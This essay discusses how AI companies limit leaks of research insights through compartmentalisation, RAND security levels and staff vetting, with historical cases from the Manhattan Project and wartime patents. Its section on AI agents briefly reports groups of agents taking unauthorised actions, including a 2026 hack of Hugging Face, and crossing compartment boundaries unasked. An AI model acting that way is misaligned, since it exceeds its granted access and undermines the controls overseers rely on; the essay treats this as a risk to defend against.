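Aschenbrenner accepts that security slows research, but argues that the country is better off with secret progress at 90% of full speed than with faster progress that rivals steal at once. A single company may still refuse to slow down, because it alone would lose ground to other American companies, while the whole country would share the benefit.

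That comparison assumes that rivals steal everything without the extra security and nothing with it. A 10% slowdown sets a leader back about 1.2 months a year, so a six-month lead would be gone in five years if its rival didn't slow down too. The extra security preserves the lead only if it slows the rival at least as much as the leader. Whether it would depends on how much of the rival's progress comes from leaks, which nobody knows.

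*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of how AI might develop, puts China about six months behind the best American systems until early 2027, when it steals the weights of the most advanced American model. Dean thought methods would be even easier to steal than weights. The most important information from a month's research would fit in about ten kilobytes of text, while a model's weights would take up around two terabytes. He estimated that about 1,000 employees at a leading company had broad access to such information, and that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get some of it.

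### What has happened since

Aschenbrenner's 24 months ended in mid-2026. China quickly got the kind of method he was worried about. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI described it as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. There is no public evidence that DeepSeek stole the method, and its engineers could have worked it out themselves after seeing o1.

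The American lead has not grown to years, but its size can't show whether leaks are the reason. Aschenbrenner could argue that they are, and the lack of proven thefts doesn't refute him, since most successful thefts would stay hidden. But the lead would also be short if competent researchers with similar aims independently reached similar answers.

Aschenbrenner's figure of 10 to 100 times depends on a long lead. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a rival would need ten times the computing power if its methods were about two years old, and 100 times if they were more than four years old. If it were four to eight months behind, it would need 1.4 to 2.1 times as much. Even if efficiency grew sixfold a year, a rival eight months behind would need about 3.3 times as much. Secrets of that value are comparable with the chip controls in Aschenbrenner's own estimate, but much less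 decisive than he expected.

Dean's forecast of a six-month gap has held up fairly well, although he forecast the gap to unreleased American systems and the measurements cover released ones. The date he predicted for the theft of weights has not yet come. He also expected China to start merging its AI companies into one national project around mid-2026. There is little sign of that in the models, as Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek were all still releasing their own in 2026.

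### What limits the loss

A leak shortens the leading company's lead only by the time its rival would have needed to find the insight anyway. If a Chinese team is three months from discovering a training method, stealing it today saves that team three months, however long the leading company worked on it.

Secrecy can matter enormously when a rival would not otherwise have found the answer. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* recounts how Enrico Fermi, working on the American atomic bomb project, reluctantly kept his measurements of graphite unpublished. In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe wrongly concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons to be useful in a reactor. With no published result to reveal the error, the German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner considers a decisive mistake. An AI company's record of what works and what fails could be as valuable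 to a rival about to make an expensive error. But this is one famous case, picked because secrecy worked.

Computing power also limits what a thief can gain. If a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power stole a full year's insights, the effect would be like tripling the rival's computing power, which would still leave it with less than a third of what it needed to keep up. AI 2027 depicts China in a similar position, falling behind largely because it lacks chips.

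The available figures suggest that Chinese companies may not need many American training methods. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing power used for GPT-5. Kimi came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150, a difference well within the margin of error. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, half a year of progress would reduce the computing power needed by a factor of only 1.7. Distillation or tuning to public tests could explain part of the remaining difference, and Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. But if Moonshot AI's methods are that efficient, it has more to gain from extra chips than from OpenAI's training secrets.

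If a leak gave a rival country the leader's methods and that country then had more computing power, it would overtake the leader rather than just catch up. Aschenbrenner thinks China may be able to build large data centres faster than the United States.

A company that keeps its ideas secret also loses what outsiders would have done with them. Researchers elsewhere found uses for the transformer that Google's own staff had not, and American companies can read DeepSeek's published methods just as DeepSeek read theirs. Dean expected Chinese companies to gain more from sharing than from secrecy for as long as they were behind. How much a leading company would gain from publishing more is unclear and would depend on whether its rivals published too.

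The most pessimistic view of security implies that further leaks would do little damage. Situational Awareness quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was already downloading all American AI research every night. If he was right, America has kept its lead of several months without keeping any of its research secret, so the lead must come from something else, such as chips or the skill of the staff.

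### The chance of at least one leak

So far the question has been what a leak costs. How likely one is depends on how many people the company tells, as the first section's example showed. In general, if each of n people independently has a chance p of leaking a secret in a given year, each keeps it with a chance of 1 − p, and all of them keep it with a chance of (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

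P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Nobody has measured p for AI companies, so the table uses the invented rate of 0.1% a year from the earlier example. The last two columns show how many months, on average, the company would have the insight to itself before it leaked or the rival discovered it independently, assuming that independent discovery would take six months or two years.

| Informed staff | Chance of a leak within a year | Average wait for the first leak | Months kept out of 6 | Months kept out of 24 |
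|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 years | 5.9 | 21.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 year | 4.7 | 10.4 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 4 months | 3.1 | 4.0 |

If 1,000 staff know about an insight, a leak within the year is more likely than not. The company still keeps most of the benefit if rivals would have found the insight themselves in six months, but it loses more than half if they would have taken two years. Keeping the group small therefore matters most for insights that rivals are unlikely to find soon.

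Dean's forecast made a more alarming assumption, that about 0.5% of informed staff at American companies were already passing on secrets, as spies or under coercion. He says this is roughly consistent with the rate among the most important employees of the Manhattan Project. The figure is the share compromised at one moment, not a yearly rate, so it can't replace p in the table, but the same arithmetic applies. A group of 100 would have a 39% chance of including at least one such person, and a group of 200 a 63% chance.

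The formula is wrong in several ways because leaks by different people are not independent. For example, a hacker who breaks into the company's chat system gets what everyone wrote there, whether 100 people use it or 1,000. If the chance of such a break-in is 20% a year, again an invented figure, cutting the informed staff from 1,000 to 100 would reduce the total risk from 71% to 28%, and no further cut could bring it below 20%.

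Leaks can also come in clusters, because a spy may recruit a colleague or a disgruntled team may leave together. For the same average p, clustering makes a year with no leak more likely, but a year with a leak worse. The risk per person may also change with the size of the group, because attackers adapt. An intelligence service with only enough officers to approach 20 people won't approach 200 when the company grows, so the risk per person may fall in a larger group. It may rise in a small group whose members everyone knows.

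Some employees are also more likely to leak than others. When each person's risk is small, the total risk depends almost entirely on the sum of the individual risks. One employee with a 10% chance of leaking adds about as much risk as 100 employees with a 0.1% chance each, so a company might reduce its risk more by removing one person from a project than by removing dozens.

The company has to weigh all this against what extra researchers contribute. Each new person usually adds less than the one before, because the best ideas may already have someone working on them and larger teams spend more time coordinating. Suppose, for example, that the number of insights a group produces grows with the square root of its size. A group of 1,000 would produce 3.2 times as many as a group of 100, and a group of 3,000 would produce 5.5 times as many.

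Multiplying those figures by the months in the table gives a rough measure of how much exclusive use the company gets from its research. For insights that would last six months, the scores are 5.9 for 100 people, 14.9 for 1,000 and 17.0 for 3,000, so the company does best with 3,000 people. For insights that would last two years, the scores are 21.8, 32.8 and 21.9, so it does best with 1,000.

These scores depend on the invented numbers and assume that everyone in the group knows every secret. They also leave out the value of an insight after it leaks, although the company can still use it. Including that value would favour larger groups, particularly at a company that cares more about building better models than about staying ahead of China.

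## Dividing knowledge among staff

A company with 1,000 researchers can divide its secrets so that each person knows only what their job requires, which security specialists call compartmentalisation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat this as the central principle for protecting insights, and the experts they consulted strongly agreed that it is needed.

They also describe dividing knowledge among staff as a compromise. A company can't lock away its insights as it can its weights, so it limits how many insights any one person, laptop or account holds.

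### How division changes the odds

If 1,000 staff know all of a company's secrets and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year (an invented rate), the chance of at least one leak that year is 63%. Anyone who leaks can give away everything, so the company loses 63% of its secrets on average.

If the company splits the same people into five groups of 200 and gives each group a fifth of the secrets, each group has a 1 − 0.999^200 = 18% chance of a leak. The expected share of secrets exposed falls from 63% to 18%.

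The chance that something leaks is still 63%, because the company employs the same 1,000 people. But the most likely loss is now one group's secrets, and the chance of losing all five groups' secrets in the same year is only about one in 5,000. Dividing the knowledge protects the company very well if a rival needs all five parts to build a comparable model. It helps much less if any one part contains an idea as short and valuable as the transformer.

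The example leaves out the people who have to fit the parts together. If 50 of the 1,000 staff know everything and the other 950 form five groups of 190, 240 people know each secret. The expected share exposed rises only slightly, to 21%. But there is a 4.9% chance that at least one of the 50 leaks and can give away everything, which is roughly 250 times the chance of losing everything when the groups don't overlap. The company therefore has to choose those 50 people with particular care.

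### How a company builds compartments

A company first has to specify what it is protecting. At RAND's level 3, where formal compartments begin, the company writes down each compartment's purpose, the kinds of insight it may contain, and the computer systems and code repositories that belong to it. Each compartment gets a codeword so that staff can refer to it in a contract or support request without revealing its contents. The list that matches codewords to contents is also secret.

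The company then has to decide where to draw the boundaries between compartments, which is difficult because research ideas overlap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest separating insights that different people need, or that exist in different forms, such as code and documents. Techniques that work on many kinds of model, or that will stay valuable for a long time, should have tighter boundaries. A company might separate model design from data processing, or its existing models from its plans for future ones. Smaller compartments limit the damage from a leak, but staff then have to ask for information from other compartments more often.

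Each compartment has a list of the people allowed access. Managers record every change to the list and regularly check it against the permissions and door passes that people actually have. Members sign a confidentiality agreement specific to the compartment and learn what they may tell colleagues outside it.

Software enforces the access list. When a manager removes someone's name, that person loses access to all the connected systems at once. Files carry labels for their compartment and sensitivity, and the operating system can use these labels to stop people from saving restricted files to an outside storage service.

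Finally, the company's systems record when someone reads or copies material from another compartment, and they raise an alarm if, for example, someone repeatedly copies files from several compartments to one place. An insider who wants all the information has to collect it piece by piece, and the systems may detect him doing so.

### From informal habits to separate buildings

RAND's level 1 has no compartments. At level 2, managers share sensitive results only with the teams that need them, and anyone who wants wider access has to justify it. This costs little, but no software enforces it, and staff must accept a less open culture than many AI companies are used to.

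At level 4, each compartment encrypts its files with its own keys, so an attacker who controls every server in one compartment still can't read the files in another. The operating system also tracks information as it moves. If a researcher copies part of a restricted document into a new file, the new file inherits the restrictions. Two people must approve access to the most sensitive insights. Each copy of critical data carries a mark that identifies its recipient, and the company may circulate slightly different versions of a training recipe to see which one turns up outside. (A false detail planted for this purpose could also mislead an honest colleague.)

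Separate keys matter because dividing people doesn't stop a hacker who breaks into a system they all share. In the earlier example, where such a break-in has a 20% chance of happening each year, dividing the 1,000 staff into five groups reduces the expected share of secrets exposed from 71% to 35%. If each group's files require a separate break-in, and the attacker can make only one attempt a year with the same 20% chance of success, the share falls to 21%.

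At level 5, staff in the most sensitive compartments belong to no other compartment, and anyone who transfers may have to wait through a cooling-off period. The compartments use separate buildings and suppliers. Data moves between them only on physical media, with two people watching.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing power. Dr. Chen, who chooses training data on another team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data.

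| Level | How Dr. Chen gets her answer | What an attacker gets through her account or her team's systems |
|---|---|---|
| No security measures | A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she saves it to her laptop | The whole recipe |
| 1 | She reads the whole recipe in the training team's repository | The whole recipe, as from any employee's account |
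| 2 | Her manager asks the training team's leader, who sends a summary | The summary |
| 3 | A member of the training compartment writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the monitoring system flags the transfer | The summary, with a risk of setting off an alarm by asking for more |
| 4 | Two members of the training compartment approve the summary, and the system marks her copy | The summary, in a copy that the company can trace to her |
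| 5 | An administrative office passes on her request, a security officer reviews the summary, and two people hand it over on physical media | The summary; the recipe would require a separate operation against the other compartment |

This example understates the drawbacks of compartmentalisation, because Dr. Chen knows what to ask and can get her answer from a summary. Researchers often don't know what would help them until they see it. If she could have improved the recipe by reading it, neither she nor the training team would ever find out.

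### Tents at OpenAI and a closed building at Meta

OpenAI restricts information about a project to certain staff, a practice it calls "tenting". While it was developing its reasoning model o1, codenamed Strawberry, only colleagues cleared for the project could discuss it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying*, which drew on the Financial Times. The company later applied project-by-project clearance more widely.

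SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that one person told the newspaper "you either had everything or nothing". All-or-nothing access keeps useful information from people outside a project, while letting any insider who is admitted see all of it. The same person said that OpenAI had since begun to give more people access to only the parts they needed, which is closer to what RAND recommends.

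Much of OpenAI's technical information was evidently outside its information "tents". *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters investigation published by NDTV in November 2026, cited five people familiar with the company's practices. They said that anybody with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of many of its projects. Much of the code was in one shared repository, and some research documents were on the collaboration services GitHub and Slack, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. OpenAI responded that its most sensitive projects were on separate systems with restricted access, and that the shared repository did not contain model weights or all of its critical information.

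Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI guarded a few flagship projects closely and the rest loosely. Sharing code lets engineers reuse one another's work and fix a bug once for everyone. But the loosely guarded projects probably contain some insights that a rival would want.

OpenAI has also divided its offices, using turnstiles and "tented spaces" and putting private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Constantin (2026) reported this in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, citing another Financial Times article. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park, California, that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The closed building keeps the lab's work from the rest of Meta, but it doesn't limit what the researchers inside can learn from one another.

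### What division costs

SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI's tents made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development, but it gave no figure for the slowdown. In August 2026 OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on security infrastructure, according to a Reuters source cited by NDTV. That work covered more than the tents, and NDTV did not report how long the engineers would stay on it.

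Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that leading AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because they compete so closely. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security.

One drawback of dividing knowledge among staff is duplicated work. Two teams that can't see each other's results may both solve the same problem, or one may spend a month on an approach the other has already abandoned. Failed experiments are especially easy to repeat because teams rarely announce them.

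Division also prevents people from combining ideas. Among 1,000 people, 499,500 pairs could compare notes. Splitting them into five closed groups of 200 leaves 99,500 pairs, so the company gives up 80% of the possible conversations to reduce its expected losses from 63% to 18%. Most of those conversations would never have happened or would have produced nothing useful. A company that puts boundaries between teams with little to say to each other therefore loses much less than 80% of the useful conversations, but it has to guess in advance which teams those are.

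Large groups also catch more mistakes, for the same reason that they leak more. If each person who understands a method has a 1% chance of noticing a particular flaw in it, a group of 20 has an 18% chance of finding the flaw and a group of 200 has an 87% chance.

Some flaws concern safety. In 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of telling an outside researcher about the internal designs of its models, according to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The company says they broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising concerns. The three dispute this and say the company never explained in writing what they had mishandled. They had warned colleagues that possible new designs could make models more capable but harder to understand or control.

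Safety researchers may most need to examine the model designs that an AI company most wants to hide. Anthropic faced this conflict when it agreed to give staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic excluded model designs from that access because it considered them too likely to leak.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known example of dividing knowledge within a large research effort. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, considered compartmentalisation central to security. His rule was that people should know everything they needed for their own jobs and nothing else. Most of the tens of thousands of workers at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not learn what they were making until the United States bombed Hiroshima.

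Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, was more open. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on a weekly colloquium at which scientists from different divisions discussed one another's problems. Groves disliked the risk but let it continue.

At least two of the laboratory's physicists were spying for the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born member of the British team, handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, who had arrived at 18, independently passed on information about the same design. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed that design.

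This is a weaker argument against the colloquium than it looks, because both men worked on implosion, the technique that made the bomb work by crushing a plutonium core with explosives. They would have needed to know the most important secret even under strict compartmentalization. Stricter rules might have limited what else they learned.

In 1951 a committee of the US Congress estimated that the atomic spies known at the time had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months. Later estimates mostly fall between one and two years. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors, no matter how much its scientists knew about the bomb's design.

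Secrecy also created safety risks. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that staff at Oak Ridge who did not know what enriched uranium could do were storing it in dangerous quantities. Los Alamos had to get permission to explain that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction.

Richard Feynman described young army technicians at Los Alamos who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They had finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them about the bomb, they began inventing better procedures and finished nine problems in three months, nine times as fast. This is one man's recollection, and more practice would have made them faster anyway. But practice alone can hardly explain a ninefold difference, and the technicians could hardly have improved a process whose purpose they didn't know.

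### Secret patents in the Second World War

American patents provide better statistical evidence. Under a law of July 1940, the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep an application secret and could withhold the patent. It issued about 11,200 of these orders during the war, for roughly one in 25 applications. Anyone who disobeyed risked two years in prison. On 30 November 1945, the office lifted nearly all the orders still in force.

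In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Daniel Gross (2022) used that mass release to measure how secrecy affected later research. An invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years, but one from early 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared how often later patents cited secret patents and other patents from the same year and technical class. He then tested whether patents that had stayed secret longer were cited less, relative to the others.

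Among inventors without a contract from the government's wartime research office, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, which stayed secret longer. The difference came mainly from citing patents filed three or four years after the original, and then faded. Patents by inventors with a contract showed no such difference. Gross concludes that long secrecy prevented a generation of follow-up inventions but did not suppress the ideas permanently.

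He found no detectable effect for contractors. Contractors could ask for permission to share a secret invention with approved people, especially military suppliers, which may be why secrecy did less harm to later work on their inventions. If so, an AI company could avoid much of the harm from compartments by making it easy for researchers to get approval to share information.

Companies also moved away from fields in which the government repeatedly ordered secrecy. Gross estimates that if a company had received secrecy orders on all its wartime applications in a field, its chance of filing any patent there in 1946–1950, compared with its pre-war record, was 27 percentage points lower than if it had received almost none. The gap was still about 25 points in 1956–1960. Among companies with fewer than 20 pre-war patents, the gap in 1946–1950 was 67 points.

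The policy seems to have kept the inventions hidden. Gross took 1,143 new words from the titles of wartime patents and tracked their use in other patents and a large collection of digitised books. Words from secret patents spread no faster than the others until 1945, when their use jumped.

Not all of this applies to AI companies. The secrecy orders took away inventors' patents and could stop them selling their inventions, but an AI company that divides its staff can still use and sell what they produce. The finding about follow-up inventions is more relevant, because researchers can't build on work in other compartments that they never see. Even so, the overall effect on invention may have been small, since the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

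### When division is worth its cost

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about measures that would slow research or change a company's culture. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that both sides generally accepted that strong security was needed and would be expensive, but they differed on whether it was worth the expense for a particular company. Some experts from conventional cybersecurity also doubted the value of advanced physical measures, such as shielded and soundproofed rooms, which most experts from the intelligence world thought essential against states.

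As with the size of a research group, the value of dividing knowledge depends heavily on how soon rivals would find an insight themselves. If they would take two years, telling 200 people instead of 1,000 lengthens the company's exclusive use from 10.4 months to 19.8 at the invented leak rate. Measured by total months of exclusive use, compartments would then be worthwhile even if they cut the number of insights the company produced by almost half.

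If rivals would find the insight in six months, the company keeps it for 5.7 months instead of 4.7, and compartments are worthwhile only if they reduce its research by less than about 17%. Both limits are too high, because they again leave out an insight's value after it leaks. Aschenbrenner's estimate that good security would slow research by 10% is below both, but it is only a guess. A company could reasonably put its few long-lasting insights in strict compartments and leave the short-lived ones to managers' judgement.

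### AI agents

AI agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing code or running experiments with little supervision, could make small compartments much easier to maintain. If a project that once needed 200 informed staff needed only 40 because agents did the rest, its yearly chance of a leak by staff would fall from 18% to 4% at the invented rate. A company can also delete an agent's working notes when a task ends, which it can't do with an employee's memory.

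An agent that can read everything undermines compartments, because anyone who can query it can get information from all of them. The size of a shared repository used to offer some protection, because a spy had to know where to look. According to Mediafax, concern about OpenAI's openness grew as agents became able to search large amounts of material quickly. Alfozan allegedly asked Codex about OpenAI's Saudi meetings, which would be one such search.

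One remedy is to give an agent only the access of the person it works for, and to use a fresh copy for each compartment. This makes the agent less useful, since much of its value to an engineer comes from knowing the rest of the code. It also fails if the company has trained the underlying model on its own secrets, because the model may then reveal them to someone who has no access to the files. From level 2 upwards, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend controls on the use of insights as training data. At level 4, they would also bar developers who work with sensitive insights from using coding assistants that send data to an outside company.

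Agents may also cross a boundary when nobody has asked them to. Mint describes a series of unauthorised actions by groups of agents, going back to a July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Confidentiality agreements and managers' disapproval deter people, who can lose their jobs or end up in court, but give little protection against agents. A company that lets agents do much of its research may therefore need the technical barriers of levels 3 and 4 even if it isn't worried about the attackers those levels are meant to stop.

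## Vetting and restricting staff

A company can divide its secrets among its staff, but somebody still has to know each one. Vetting means checking these people's backgrounds, contacts and finances before they get access and while they have it. Vetting and rules on what staff may do are meant to make each person less likely to leak.

The table shows the RAND level at which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add each measure to protect insights.

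| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | | Background screening for sensitive roles | | Government clearance or an equivalent |
| At work | Security training; protected channels for whistleblowers | Software that flags unusual behaviour; spot checks | Surveillance of movements and messages; compulsory holidays; searches at the exit | No discussion of insights outside approved areas |
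| Private life | | | Disclosure of risky relationships; review of publications and social media | Possibly housing on site |
| Travel | | | Approval in advance | Bans for some roles or destinations |
| Remote work | | No personal devices for AI research | Approved fixed locations only | None that involves insights |
| Leaving | Structured exit procedure | | | |

### Applying for a job

A company first has to find out whether applicants are who they claim to be. Anthropic wrote in its filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, made before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there and that it expected more to try. In the sentence Constantin quotes, Anthropic doesn't give a number or say whether anyone succeeded. These attempts had already happened, unlike the remote dangers that companies also routinely list in such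 filings. Anthropic's filing contains 93 pages of risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Generative AI makes the deception easier. It can forge documents, write applications and feed an applicant answers during a live remote interview, so a small group can pursue many jobs at once, according to TechRadar's *A candidate who was hostile from day one never produces that baseline*. Meeting applicants in person would stop some of this, but it would not expose a genuinely qualified researcher who also works for an intelligence service.

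Screening applicants for spies produces many false alarms, because spies are rare. Suppose that one in 1,000 applicants is a spy, and that a check catches 80% of spies but also flags 2% of honest people (all three figures are invented). Out of 10,000 applicants, the check would flag eight of the ten spies and about 200 honest people. A company that rejected everyone flagged would turn away about 25 honest applicants for each spy it caught, and would still let two spies through.

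### At work

At level 3, software learns how each employee normally uses the company's systems and raises an alarm when that changes, for instance when someone downloads far more than usual. This is suited to catching a loyal employee who starts spying, but it works badly against a spy who has been collecting material since their first day, because the software will have learned the spying as normal behaviour.

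Level 4 is much stricter. A security team combines building entry records with information on staff travel, unusual meetings and the content of messages. Staff with powerful access must take holidays and rotate duties, so that their stand-ins have a chance to notice anything odd. Guards may search people's bags and clothing when they leave a secure area.

Searching employees for hard drives cannot stop them from leaving with ideas they remember. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, an American policy institute, told Axios that insider theft is hard to catch without constantly filming employees or checking them every time they leave the building, and that "there really is no perfect solution."

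Surveillance can also expose an employee who is preparing a safety complaint, and staff who know this may keep quiet. RAND puts whistleblower protection at level 2, before any heavier monitoring. That order also makes sense for security, because an employee with a safe way to complain has less reason to go to an outsider.

### Travel, home and private life

At level 4, employees who know the most sensitive insights must disclose any relationship that could create a conflict of interest or expose them to coercion. Staff need approval for foreign travel, especially to high-risk countries, and must not open restricted material from a hotel or a shared office. At level 5, some staff are barred from travelling to certain places and may have to live beside the laboratory.

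These rules would be a drastic change for AI researchers, who are used to attending conferences and working across several countries. They would also make the company less attractive to people with other job offers, even if no spy ever approached it.

Senior executives know a great deal and are the hardest people to restrict. In November 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, a businesswoman who US officials believe was working for China's Ministry of State Security. China denies any espionage, and Nvidia's board doesn't think the affair compromised company secrets, Ma reported. A rule on disclosing relationships would have helped only if the chief executive had obeyed it. "Security teams don't have a veto," the recruiter Kathy Lavinder told Reuters. Aernout Reijmer, a former security chief at the chip-equipment maker ASML,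 guessed that 90% of companies he knew ignored the risk of a spy getting close to an executive.

Huang resigned, but the board reinstated him 11 days later. According to Albeu's *Sa u kushton spiunazhi gjigantëve të teknologjisë?*, the board said senior US officials had advised that his return posed no risk to national security. Nvidia had lost more than $2.5 trillion in market value after he left, and few boards would apply the rules for ordinary researchers to someone that valuable.

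### Leaving

In an exit procedure, the employer closes the departing person's accounts, recovers their devices and reminds them of what they have promised to keep secret. This costs little, so it appears as early as level 2. The weeks before someone resigns matter as much as the last day. Ding, for example, downloaded Google's files before he gave notice.

A company can do little about what a former employee remembers. California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, voids nearly all agreements not to work for a competitor, so a researcher can leave and immediately join a rival. Trade-secret law still forbids him to hand over his old employer's methods, but the employer has to discover and prove that he did.

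### Why the strictest levels need a government

Only a government can grant a security clearance, and in the United States a company can normally sponsor its staff for one only if it has government work that requires it. A company also can't search intelligence files to see whether an applicant's business partner is a known foreign agent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore expect companies that want level 4 or 5 to need partnerships with the national security agencies. They advise starting years ahead because clearances and secure buildings take a long time to arrange.

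State law also restricts vetting. A California employer that pays an outside firm to investigate an applicant's background must disclose the scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the applicant request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which studies state-sponsored espionage, told a Senate committee that these duties can prevent checks for foreign influence, because an employer shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to the person being assessed. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests that the government could do the check, keep the evidence and give the company only a recommendation. A June 2026 presidential memorandum already lists help with vetting among the services security agencies may offer AI companies.

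This would solve the company's problem but disadvantage the applicant. An applicant whom the government had confused with someone of the same name might never learn why he lost the job, and so could not correct the mistake.

Clearance doesn't guarantee loyalty either. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while selling secrets to Moscow. RAND's team says level 5 clearance protects more directly than level 4 against an employee planted by a foreign state, but still imperfectly.

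### What the companies are doing

AI companies are now hiring people to catch spies. Data from the employment tracker Revelio Labs, which Ma cites from Reuters, show that Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. Over the same part of 2026, OpenAI hired 22, up from nine in 2025, and Nvidia hired 16. Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year, and Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, says there are not enough experienced people to fill them.

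Some of the recruits watch for hackers and foreign agents outside the company, while others watch colleagues. Constantin relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic has hired from the US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles. Anthropic says it vets staff strictly and monitors them for signs of insider risk. NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices* reports that in 2025 the company announced several clearance levels for employees, permissions tied to each role, and rewards for reporting risks. Google and OpenAI were already screening staff and applicants more closely in 2024, according to Euro2day's *Σκανάρει υπαλλήλους η Silicon Valley, φόβοι για κατασκοπεία από Κίνα*.

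On paper, these measures resemble RAND's level 3, but no outsider has published an assessment of how well they work. Smaller companies are probably further behind. In 2024 John Carlin, a former Justice Department official who advises companies, told Axios that some companies he met with had not thought about insider threats at all.

### Where the researchers come from

Just Security reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, found that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad.

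The usual figure for the share of top AI researchers in the United States who come from China is from MacroPolo, an American think tank that has since closed. It found that people from China made up 38% of these researchers in 2022 and Americans 37%, up from 27% and 31% in 2019. MacroPolo counted researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and assigned each to the country of their first degree, so its "Chinese" researchers include many who are now American citizens. Antena 3 gave the 2022 figures in October 2026 and stated that almost 40% of staff at American AI laboratories are Chinese. The figures don't support that statement because they also cover universities.

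AI companies don't publish the nationalities of their staff, but recent evidence suggests that Chinese researchers are central to the American effort and that most who come stay. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in mid-2025, seven of the 11 new recruits it named had been born in China. The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, traced 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found in 2025 that 87 still did.

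### Coxon's claim

In October 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September, said on a podcast that he was 90% sure China already had spies at both companies. He argued that a bigger American lead would be worth little, because China could steal the latest progress and catch up whenever it liked.

Coxon wants compulsory background checks and perhaps hiring limits like those in the aerospace industry, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim about spies irresponsible, Antena 3 reported. In the published accounts of the interview, Coxon does not name a spy or describe an incident. He worked in research rather than security, so he could see how openly colleagues shared information but had no obvious access to evidence about foreign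 agents.

He could still be right. If one employee in 2,000 were a Chinese agent, a company with 5,000 staff would have a 92% chance of employing at least one. If the rate were one in 20,000, the chance would be 22%. Being 90% confident amounts to choosing the higher rate, and nobody outside the intelligence services has any basis for choosing between the two.

The presence of a spy isn't enough to support Coxon's conclusion about the lead, because an agent in the sales department can't take a training method, and an agent in one of five compartments can't take the contents of the other four. Triolo's objection still matters even if Coxon is right, because an accusation that names nobody puts every Chinese colleague under suspicion, and none of them can disprove it.

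### What export law requires

American export law can restrict what a company tells its own employees. If an engineer in the United States shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's country (a "deemed export"), for which the company may need a licence. The rule doesn't apply to green card holders or to people the United States has accepted as refugees or granted asylum.

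Much of AI researchers' work involves no controlled technology, but a Just Security article points out that a model can produce some on request. A researcher who tests whether an unreleased model can help design a chemical weapon may receive an answer that is legally controlled, even if the model itself is not. Companies can't know in advance which answers will be controlled, so the article recommends recording what staff ask internal models and what the models answer.

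Each licence application covers one person, and the company must keep that person away from the controlled work until the government decides. The Commerce Department's rules for civilian and dual-use technology allow some sharing with citizens of partner countries without a licence, but have no comparable exception for China. The State Department's rules for military technology are stricter, and its policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. A company would probably have to exclude them from certain weapons tests, but not from its models in general.

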